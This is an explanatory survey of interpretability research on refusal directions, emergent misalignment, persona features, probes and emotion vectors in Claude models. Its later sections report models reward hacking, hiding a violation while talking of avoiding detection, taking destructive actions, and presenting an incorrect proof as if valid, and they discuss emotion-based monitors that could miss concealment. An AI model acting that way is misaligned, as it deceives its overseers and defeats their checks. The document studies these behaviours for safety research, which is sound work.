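Models also decline for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a question is too vague, asks for something the model can't do, or assumes that the model has a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In Gemma 2, the typical cosine similarity between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety and content policy grouped together, separately from those for missing information or missing abilities.

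Despite these differences, pushing along almost any of the directions had the same effect on refusals. In Gemma 2, each of the 11 made the model refuse 92% to 100% of the requests it should refuse and 93% to 100% of the benign ones. The two rates rose together, so none of the directions made the model better at telling the two groups apart. The only direction that didn't raise refusals was the one for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left both rates at their starting level of about 50%.

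The wording of the refusals did differ with the direction. The direction for requests that treat the model as human produced replies that the model is not human, the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produced refusals that mentioned harm and illegality. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single shared control on whether the model refuses and differ mainly in how it refuses.

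For example, each direction could have three numbers. The first sets how strongly the model refuses, the second adds safety wording and the third adds confused wording. If the safety direction is (0.71, 0.71, 0) and the incomplete-request direction is (0.71, 0, 0.71), their cosine similarity is 0.5.

| Activation | Refusal | Safety wording | Confused wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 0 | 0 | 0 |
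| Ordinary request, safety direction added | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Ordinary request, incomplete-request direction added | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Harmful request | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful request, safety direction removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Incomplete request | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Incomplete request, safety direction removed | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Adding either direction raises refusal by the same amount, and the choice of direction affects only the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction eliminates refusal of the harmful request but only halves refusal of the incomplete one. Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern in their models. When they removed the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the four non-safety categories.

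Joad and colleagues take the surviving refusals as a sign that these categories rely on additional components. That may be true of real models, but refusals could also survive as they do in the example, where there is only one refusal number and half of it remains because the safety direction isn't aligned with it.

Their analysis with sparse autoencoders gives some support to the idea that different kinds of refusal share a common core. A small set of features was active across all 11 kinds, while a larger number appeared in only one or a few kinds and matched particular styles or subjects. Averaging the strongest refusal features for one kind gave a direction that raised refusal much as the original directions did. Random features had much weaker effects.

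### Shared knob and shared mechanism

Even if pushing along any of several directions changes refusal, the model may not use the same internal step to produce different kinds of refusal on ordinary inputs. One reason is that very different directions can have the same effect on the output, as the null-space proof described earlier shows. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, two directions 81 degrees apart had indistinguishable effects on a model's behaviour.

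Similar directions are not conclusive evidence of a shared mechanism. Joad and colleagues computed ten of their 11 directions by subtracting the average for the same pool of benign requests. Suppose the averages for benign requests and for two kinds of refused request are equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. The directions from the benign average to the two refused ones are then 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5, even if the two kinds of refusal have nothing in common except being different from benign requests. The cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues typically found are therefore weak evidence of a common component by themselves.

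Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, avoided this problem by giving each kind of refusal its own matched benign requests. They wrote 213 sets of four requests that shared a topic and format. In each set, one request was about something the model couldn't know, one violated a safety rule, and two were close variants that the model should answer. The directions for the two kinds of refusal reached cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models, which is much better evidence of a common component.

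Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along the line midway between the two. This adds nothing to the cosines, because two directions with cosine $s$ always project onto their midline by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+s}{2}}$$

which is 0.92 for $s = 0.70$ and 0.95 for $s = 0.79$. Even two perpendicular directions would score 0.71.

The transfer test by Son and colleagues is more informative, and it shows that safety refusals and knowledge refusals overlap unevenly. A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their benign variants was right 80% to 86% of the time on knowledge refusals. One trained on knowledge refusals was right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50%. Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing, through a step common to both kinds, and specifies the reason in later layers.

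Using matched pairs, Itai and colleagues likewise found a common component. They studied three reasons to decline: an ambiguous question (such as when the film *Casino Royale* came out, without saying which version), a question about something made up, and a harmful request. Pushing along the direction for one reason also changed how often the model declined for the others, while random directions had no effect.

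In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) separated how a model refuses from whether it refuses. They took requests that Gemma 2 declines because they ask about its own instructions, and added the direction for harmful content. The model still refused in more than 80% of cases, but words about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was 1.13 to 2.16. Adding the direction for questions about the model itself to harmful requests had a much smaller effect on wording.

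They also removed groups of sparse-autoencoder features. Removing those for harmful content cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Removing those for questions about the model cut refusals of such questions from 100% to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Each removal mostly spared the other kind of refusal, which suggests two mechanisms, but the evidence is weakened by how refusals were counted, with a program that matches typical refusal phrases. When another language model judged the replies about the model's instructions, 90% were still refusals or evasions after the removal, so much of the apparent loss of refusal was a change of phrasing. The samples were also small, at 10 to 20 requests per group.

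A model can also refuse because someone has told it to. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, instructed two small models to decline every request, including harmless ones such as explaining the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. Several different directions could each control safety refusals about equally well. These directions had little effect on the instructed refusals, and even five directions derived for the purpose did not control those reliably. The researchers computed the five from completed replies, so they may represent text that contains a refusal instead of the decision to refuse, and other directions might work better. That limitation does not as easily explain why the safety directions had so little effect, so safety refusals and obedience to an instruction to refuse seem to differ in more than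 style.

Together, the experiments suggest that changing one direction can control safety refusals, and that part of this direction is also involved in some other kinds of refusal. They are evidence against the direction being the only cause of refusal, and against treating it as the model's representation of harm.

### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that after they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on examples of insecure code, it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Such broadly bad behaviour after narrow training is called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, reproduced it by training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for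 ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The researchers wanted to know what the training had changed inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and proceeded in three steps:

1. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the bad training, and ranked the features by how much their activation had risen.
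2. They took the top 1,000 and steered with each, to see which made the original model misbehave and which, when reduced, made the retrained models behave.
3. They kept the ten with the strongest control and read the texts that activated each one most.

The strongest feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the retrained models. The researchers suggest that the model learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, and that it produces bad advice more easily when one of the unpleasant characters is active. On this account, training on bad advice strengthens that character, which then affects the rest of the model's behaviour.

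The change in the feature's activation also predicted misalignment, separating every misaligned model in the study from every well-behaved one. This is partly because the researchers had ranked features by how much they rose in nine of the misaligned models, but the separation also held for the models not used in the ranking. The feature's activation rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, though the models still scored zero on the test of bad behaviour at that level. They began to fail it only when somewhere between 25% and 75% of the data was bad.

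The study contains evidence against a sole cause, since nine other features also controlled the behaviour. Many responded to sarcasm or satire, and they were related to the toxic persona but distinct from it. Different features produced different misbehaviour. For example, steering with the toxic persona increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Each set of bad training data gave its own mixture of faults, and no mixture matched the effect of any one feature. The single misalignment score combines several behaviours, so a feature can have the strongest control over the total without controlling every part of it.

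### A second feature that restores good behaviour

In December 2025, Tom Dupré la Tour reversed this search in OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*. He took the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most after the bad training and tested whether restoring them would repair the models. Several did. The feature that had fallen furthest worked best, reducing misaligned answers to below 1% in all the misaligned models without making the text incoherent. He called it the "assistant persona" feature because it responds to instructional, explanatory writing and is most active at the marker that opens each of the model's replies.

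The second study shows that a researcher can leave the toxic persona feature alone, raise a different one, and get the same repair as subtracting the toxic persona. Both features are therefore sufficient controls. The toxic persona is still a control, but it is not the only quantity that determines how the model behaves, although the first study alone might have suggested that it was the sole cause of emergent misalignment.

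Changing the toxic persona feature could make good models bad or repair bad ones. Many of the restoring features also repaired bad models, but reducing them had limited success in making the original model bad. Dupré la Tour infers that toxic features drive the bad behaviour, while assistant features protect against it.

This asymmetry can arise if the model misbehaves when the toxic feature $t$ is greater than the protective feature $p$.

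| State | t | p | t − p | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 1 | −1 | good |
| Original model, t raised | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | bad |
| Original model, p lowered to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | good |
| After bad training | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | bad |
| After bad training, t lowered to zero | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | good |
| After bad training, p raised | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | good |

Lowering $p$ to zero doesn't make the original model misbehave, because nothing is pushing it to. "Driver" and "protection" describe this well, but both features act through one difference. The two studies are therefore equally compatible with a single later quantity, which neither measured, and with two separate mechanisms.

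Repairing a model also doesn't reliably show what went wrong in it. One of the ten best restoring features responds to sad news and expressions of remorse, and it seems unlikely that the bad advice harmed the model by removing grief. Ordinary training can repair the models too. When Wang and colleagues took a model corrupted by insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, its bad answers almost disappeared.

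### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for one direction that measures how far a model is behaving as its usual helpful self, using three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester, and averaged its activations for each character over up to 1,200 replies. They also averaged its activations when it answered as itself. The Assistant Axis is the average for the model as itself minus the mean of the character averages.

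The direction along which the characters varied most was similar in all three models and pointed roughly the same way as the Assistant Axis (the cosine was above 0.71 in the middle of each model). Professional roles lay at one end and fantastical ones at the other, with the model's default character almost at the professional extreme. Depending on the model, though, it took between 4 and 19 such directions to account for 70% of the variation between characters.

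Steering away from the assistant end of the axis made the models more likely to leave their usual role and adopt another persona. When told to act as an economist, Qwen normally replied that it was a language model, but with this steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful replies to prompts that asked the model to play a harmful character, usually because the model gave a harmless answer instead.

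The axis is weaker as a predictor of harm. Lu and colleagues began conversations by giving the model one of the 275 roles and an unrelated question, measured the projection of its reply onto the axis, and then asked a harmful question. The projection correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The role affects both the projection and the later answer, so the correlation doesn't show that the position on the axis caused the harm.

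Replies near the assistant end of the direction were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Replies far from it were sometimes followed by harmful ones and sometimes not, because distance from the assistant doesn't show which character the model has adopted instead. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gives more harmful answers. A low projection is therefore a reason to check the model's next answers, but doesn't by itself show that they will be harmful.

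Lu and colleagues also followed the projection through longer conversations, with other AI models playing the user. It stayed near the assistant end during programming and writing help and moved away from it during conversations about emotional troubles or the model's own nature. The text of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. The position therefore mostly reflects what the user has just said, so "drift" is a slightly misleading name for changes in it, although a conversation can keep producing similar messages.

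Finally, they prevented the projection from falling below its typical value for the assistant. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful replies to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. They chose the best of many settings using those same prompts and tests, so the 60% figure is probably somewhat too high. In three conversations with a simulated user in distress or with growing delusions, the unmodified models encouraged isolation or false beliefs, while the restricted models suggested contact with other people or answered more cautiously.

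## Tests on new cases and reports on deployed models

Most of the experiments on refusal and misalignment tested a direction on prompts much like those used to find it. A harder test is whether an explanation predicts cases that weren't used to build it, such as a reworded prompt, an altered problem or another kind of misbehaviour. Explanations based on activations often do badly on this test, partly because many of them start from information that researchers can read in the activations, without evidence that the model uses it.

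### Reading information from activations

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information, such as whether a text is positive or negative, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the information is decodable. Barez and colleagues list three reasons why an accurate probe can mislead. The probe may detect something that is only correlated with the target, as word frequency is with part of speech. The model's later layers may not use the information. A flexible enough probe can also score well by fitting noise.

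Joshi and colleagues describe a case where a model seems not to use information that a probe can read. Simple probes identify parts of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy. But when other researchers removed the information that such probes rely on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

A model's activations can also contain information that its answers don't reflect. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, could tell whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The model was right 50.0% of the time, no better than guessing. A probe on its activations was right 89.8% of the time on the same questions, although the probe had not been trained on arguments with those structures.

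Much of the probe's success did not depend on the premises. With them, it scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 96% of the time, and a probe for inputs without premises still did so 82% of the time. The paper's explanation is that a negated sentence often looks implausible whatever comes before it. The premises mattered much more when the two conclusions used the same words in different roles, as in "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". For those pairs, the figure was about 92% with the premises and 59% without them. So the activations hold some information about the argument's validity that the model's answers don't reflect.

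Sahoo (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, found that probes separated three supposed modes of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance when Sahoo removed the variation explained by the question's source, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Steering had no detectable effect, though a test with a sample of 20 could only have detected a large one. If each mode came from its own dataset, removing the influence of the source would also remove any real difference between the modes. The result therefore undermines the probe as evidence of distinct modes, but doesn't show that the modes are the same.

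The time at which a quantity becomes readable can also be misleading. A probe that seems to read a model's final answer halfway through the model's written reasoning may only be reading the candidate answer the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) checks for this by training a second probe on the same activations to predict that candidate. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that, during training, a quantity becomes readable before edits along the same direction change the model's answers more than control edits do.

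Failing to decode something doesn't show that the model lacks it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study of function vectors, the task patterns that function-vector heads produce. The study used models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vectors steered the output even though three decoding methods all failed to read the answer.

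### The causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about a model's internals with a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for causal questions in general. It has three rungs:

1. **Association** asks whether two things vary together. Suppose a probe on the activations at layer 12 predicts whether new texts are positive or negative with 92% accuracy. This supports the claim that sentiment is decodable from layer 12. It doesn't support the claim that layer 12 computes sentiment, or that the model uses it.
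2. **Intervention** asks whether changing one thing changes the other. A researcher could alter the part of the layer 12 activation that the probe reads and check whether the model's output changes. A change would support a claim about the effect of that edit on the prompts tested.
3. **Counterfactual** questions concern one particular case. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Would it have answered "Rome" if layer 5 had held its activation from a sentence about the Colosseum?

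Joshi and colleagues argue that copying an activation from one run into another isn't enough to answer the third question, which also requires a model of what stays fixed. This seems too strict when the whole activation is replaced. A network's calculation has no hidden randomness, so rerunning it with the replacement shows what it would have produced. Their argument is stronger for claims about concepts. The Colosseum activation may differ from the Eiffel Tower activation in much more than location, so the new run can't show what changing only the location would have done.

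The lower two rungs of the ladder correspond to the predictor and the control knob, but no rung corresponds to a sole cause. Joshi and colleagues treat uniqueness as a separate problem, the one illustrated by $a$ and $b$ in the worked example.

To see how often researchers claim more than their methods support, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main grading, comparing the wording of each claim with the method behind it. In 99 cases, a reader could take the wording as a stronger claim than the method supported, for example when researchers wrote that a model "encodes" something that a probe had decoded. Excluding 12 cases that depended only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit" leaves 87, or 47% of all the claims. This estimate is rough because seven models that repeated the grading agreed only moderately on the size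 of the gaps (0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), and the grading ignored caveats elsewhere in the papers.

### Features that a probe reads and features that a model uses

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested directly how far a probe's features overlap with those that drive the model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true, and took a probe for truth that other researchers had designed. A sparse autoencoder split the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and is active at strength $f_i$, a probe with weights $w$ reads the activation $h$ as approximately

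$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i \,(w \cdot d_i)$$

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways. The probe ranking used the size of $w \cdot d_i$, which is how strongly the probe responds to a feature. The model ranking used how much a small change in the feature altered the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

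They then removed equal-sized groups of features and counted how often the model's answer switched. "Shared" features rank high on both lists, and "probe-only" features rank high only for the probe.

| Experiment | Shared | Probe-only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 13.0% (16 features) to 26.9% (54 features) | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| Five repeats | 10.5% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Statements not used for the rankings | 12.2% | 8.5% | 1.0% |

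The paper emphasises the contrast between 27% and 6%, but the gap narrows to 12.2% against 8.5% on statements not used for the rankings. The design also creates some of the gap, because features had to influence the answer to count as shared, and the probe-only group left out the most influential ones. The small overlap between the rankings is better evidence, as is the effect on the probe, whose reading shifted by 24% when probe-only features were removed and by 5% when shared features were removed. A researcher can therefore change a probe's reading substantially while changing few of the model's answers.

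The probe ranking ignores how active each feature is, which may make the two lists look further apart than they are. A feature with $w \cdot d_i = 0.9$ that never activates contributes nothing to the probe's reading, while one with $w \cdot d_i = 0.3$ that activates at strength 5 contributes 1.5. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by a method that took activity into account, removing them switched 17.6% of answers. The probe seems to read some features that the model uses, but its weights alone don't reliably identify them.

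The shared features also don't control whether the model is honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. When instructed to deceive, the model answered correctly 40% of the time, and removing the features didn't raise that figure. The features seem to push the model towards "True" whether or not the statement is true.

### Naming the result that would refute a claim

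In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes a standard for claims that a model uses some variable. The researcher names the variable, then repeats the experiment with a control that keeps as much of the procedure as possible but removes that variable's identity. Only the difference counts as evidence:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

Here $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of the intervention built for the variable $C$, and $\Delta(I_0)$ is the effect of the control.

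Eftekharizadeh tried this on a case with a known cause. Before a multiple-choice question, the model read that an expert had concluded in favour of a particular option, which was always wrong. In three small open models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. But when they had to explain their answers, three of the four models in the study mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of explanations. Three kinds of evidence could suggest that a model still uses the cue internally when it writes the explanation, and each needs its own control.

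| Evidence | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | Those components matter for any fluent text | Other components of similar general importance |
| Copying activations from the answer into the explanation changes the explanation | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue |
| A direction predicts the cue on new questions | The model holds the information but doesn't use it | A direction built the same way from scrambled cue labels |

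In the three main models, every result that looked positive failed its control. In the strongest case, a direction accounted for 95% of the variation in the cue and had the largest effect in the study. Its effect was larger than that of a random direction with matching geometry in all three repeats. But a direction built from scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect, so at most 24% to 39% could be due to the cue itself. A fourth model passed its control on one measure, but this could be because the real and control edits differed in size.

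Eftekharizadeh treats a failed control as "not established", since the model might use the cue through a route that the experiment didn't test. The rules also forbid choosing a layer because the intervention works there, or changing the method after seeing the final test results.

The scrambled-label control would suit many of the directions in earlier studies. For Hong and colleagues' reasoning direction, it would mean shuffling the "reasoning" and "recall" labels across the questions.

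### Predicting what an edited prompt will do

Some recent tests measure directly whether knowledge of a model's internals helps predict its behaviour, without trying to establish the mechanism. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) set up a competition in which entrants predict whether a model that has solved an advanced maths problem will also solve altered versions of it. The organisers tried two simple methods on an open reasoning model with about 8 billion weights. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on signs of confidence during its reasoning was right 69% of the time. The uncertainty was 7.5 points, so the probe may have been little better than guessing.

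Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that finds unexpected behaviour and tests explanations of it by editing prompts:

1. CHIVE runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags behaviour that it didn't expect.
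3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 experiments and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A separate AI judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing the function `randomNum(10, 2)`, which returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model gave the wrong range, typically 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. The code calls the two inputs "max" and "min", although it doesn't use them that way. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses, which indicates that the original names misled the model.

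CHIVE tests behavioural explanations, not internal ones, as Karvonen and colleagues say explicitly. The experiment identifies what in the prompt matters, but not which activations or components produced the mistake. Many different internal mechanisms would fit the result.

The experiments do provide a way to test tools that read internals. Karvonen and colleagues turned them into claims of the form "this edit would change that behaviour". A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed it by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated how likely each claim was to be true, either from the conversation alone or with help from one of three tools:

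- a sparse autoencoder, with a short description of each active feature;
- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations;
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words.

None of the tools improved the predictions for either target model, Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. Using predictors from OpenAI and Google made no difference, and neither did an overnight search for better prompts and settings. The tools corrected some predictions but made others worse, which offset the gains.

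Their outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked the two as cause and effect. The natural-language autoencoder did so for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit had changed the behaviour. The predictor therefore had to guess the cause from concepts that appeared near each other. This is a practical example of the gap between decoding a concept from a model and showing that the model uses it.

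The result covers only tools that read activations. The test excluded steering and activation patching because a predictor that could edit prompts or activations might simply run the experiment. Tools like those tested had helped in earlier studies where researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk, and Karvonen and colleagues note that success on such artificial quirks may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

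Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, and the models improved on investigations they had not seen, including some from a different source of prompts. A model can predict its own behaviour well without access to the internal causes of that behaviour, and the researchers don't claim that their models have this access.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

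These questions arise with models in public use, such as Anthropic's Claude. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. The news site The Decoder reports that they used 1,000 generated stories for each emotion. They identified 171 directions, each for one emotion, such as "calm" or "desperation".

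The vectors respond to whichever emotion is relevant at a given point in a text, whether it belongs to a fictional character, the user or the model, rather than recording a lasting mood. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses two of the steering results. Adding the desperation vector increased reward hacking, which means earning a passing result through a shortcut instead of doing the task, but the model's writing showed no desperation. Steering away from calm also increased reward hacking, and the model's writing then included capitalised outbursts and open statements that it meant to cheat.

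Changing the strength of the desperation or calm vector in Sonnet 4.5 changes how often the model reward hacks. At least one of the team's experiments on misbehaviour used an earlier, unreleased version, and according to The Decoder the released version rarely misbehaves in that way. The vectors may also represent more than emotion. Desperate people in stories are often running out of options, so the average activation for "desperation" may partly represent that situation. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that story details may have influenced the vectors.

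### Three methods in the Mythos Preview system card

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. For this one, Anthropic studied the model's misbehaviour using emotion vectors, sparse-autoencoder features and an activation verbaliser, which describes activations in words. Peiris compares the card's findings for each kind of episode.

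| Episode | Emotion vectors | Sparse-autoencoder features | Verbal descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | Positive emotions increased them and negative ones reduced them | Reported, with steering for features of rule-breaking actions | Reported |
| Hiding a violation | Not reported | Concealment, strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion | Excitement while building the exploit, then talk of avoiding detection |
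| Failing at a task, then reward hacking | Desperation rose, then fell once the model found a shortcut | Not reported | Not reported |

In the destructive episodes, steering with negative emotion vectors made the model stop and think. In the failed tasks, desperation, which is also negative, rose before the model cheated. Peiris finds these results hard to reconcile. They would conflict if a single quantity, how positive or negative the emotion is, governed misbehaviour in general. But different negative emotions could have different effects, with paranoia making a model cautious and desperation making it cut corners. The two results also concern different kinds of misbehaviour. And the card reports steering only for the destructive episodes; in the failed tasks, the desperation vector was just tracked over time.

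The desperation vector alone could explain part of the reward hacking. Its rise and fall match the episodes in Mythos Preview, and steering experiments in Sonnet 4.5 support a causal role. But it could not serve as a general warning sign, because a monitor that only looked for desperation could miss destructive actions, which increased with positive emotions. Also, nobody has published the vector's readings for the episodes where the model hid a violation.

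Peiris suggests that the model may represent the situation it is in, such as having few options left or being under observation, and that the emotion vectors pick up the part of this that people describe in emotional terms. In support, steering with a vector for "perfectionist", a personality trait, reduced destructive actions much as steering with negative emotions did. Caution could account for both effects. Peiris also points to an episode in which the model tried to prove something unprovable. Activation of the desperation vector rose during genuine attempts, fell when the model settled on a trivial trick, and rose again briefly when the model expressed doubt about the trick. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as the model presented an incorrect proof.

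Peiris considers the satisfaction strange if the vectors track something like emotions, since the model had achieved nothing. But a person who believed a wrong proof, or was just glad to be finished, might be satisfied too. Peiris also argues that if desperation drove the cheating, the text should have looked desperate, but an internal cause need not affect the tone of the output. The situational account could fit almost any pattern of readings unless the relevant quantities are named in advance, because "situation" covers so many of them.

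Emotion vectors can't detect anything perpendicular to all of them, so the choice between the accounts matters for monitoring. In a model with 4,096 entries per activation, such as Llama-3.1-8B, 171 vectors could span at most 171 of the 4,096 dimensions. The card compares the emotion vectors with one feature, for unsafe and risky code. That feature's ten nearest neighbours are negative, high-intensity emotions, but the cosine similarities are only about 0.13. No such comparison is available for the features linked to concealment, and Peiris recommends making one.

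Peiris proposes two further tests on episodes that Anthropic has already recorded. In the failed tasks, researchers could check whether features linked to reward hacking become active before desperation rises. Peiris would take that as a sign that desperation only accompanies the cause of the cheating. The order alone wouldn't show this, because an earlier feature could raise desperation, which could then contribute to the cheating. Steering the features and the desperation vector separately would be more informative.

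The other test is to apply the emotion vectors to the episodes where the model hid a violation. If the vectors stayed flat while the concealment features were active, a monitor based on emotions would miss this kind of misbehaviour, even if desperation does cause reward hacking.

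## What researchers conclude about looking for one governing feature

A monitor that reads one direction takes almost no compute. In Llama-3.1-8B, the projection takes 4,096 multiplications per token, while producing the token takes roughly 8 billion, so the monitor adds about one part in two million. Steering takes similarly little compute, and a developer can switch it off without retraining the model. Arditi and colleagues turned refusal on and off with one direction in each of 13 chat models, and Dupré la Tour repaired OpenAI's misaligned models by amplifying one feature. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering was more effective than more complex methods.

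A direction that controls a behaviour is useful even if the behaviour has other causes, and this is true whichever theory of how networks work is correct. Researchers disagree about how often to expect such a direction, and whether the behaviours that matter most for safety will have one.

### Neurons with one main job

Hopes for simple features rose in the autumn of 2026, when researchers at Anthropic and at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that individual neurons are much easier to interpret than most of the field had believed. A neuron is one hidden unit in the feed-forward part of a transformer layer. For each token, it computes a single number, multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the activation. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because one neuron often fires on several seemingly unrelated inputs. The usual explanation was superposition,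 the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate those concepts.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata rejected that explanation, which he had helped to propose. He argues that a neuron starts by responding to one pattern and adds related ones as training continues. For example, one neuron responded first to "iy", then to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The best-known supposed mixture was a neuron in an image model that fired on cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed shapes, since it also fires on pool tables but not on a dobermann's face.

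In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, often with small offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He advises against relying too heavily on a single score for how clean a network is.

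In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons. The newsletter writer thezvi objects in *I Can See Everything* that going from 1.7% to 90% doesn't compare like with like. GPT-2 XL, the older model behind the 1.7% figure, allows a closer comparison. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points, so the larger doubt is how generously he judged "one main meaning". Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose and that several of the essay's examples still look like mixtures, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

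Someone who studies a list of examples for long enough may find a phrase that covers all of them, so a better test of a description is whether it predicts when the neuron fires on new text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran this test at Goodfire on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model was right 95% of the time when it used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The comparison was with random text, which is probably easier to rule out than text on a related subject. But the descriptions also let the agents write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that they had found what drives the strongest activations. The researchers found that a neuron's important activations serve a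 small number of functions and that some neurons mix unrelated ones, and they do not claim that every neuron means one thing.

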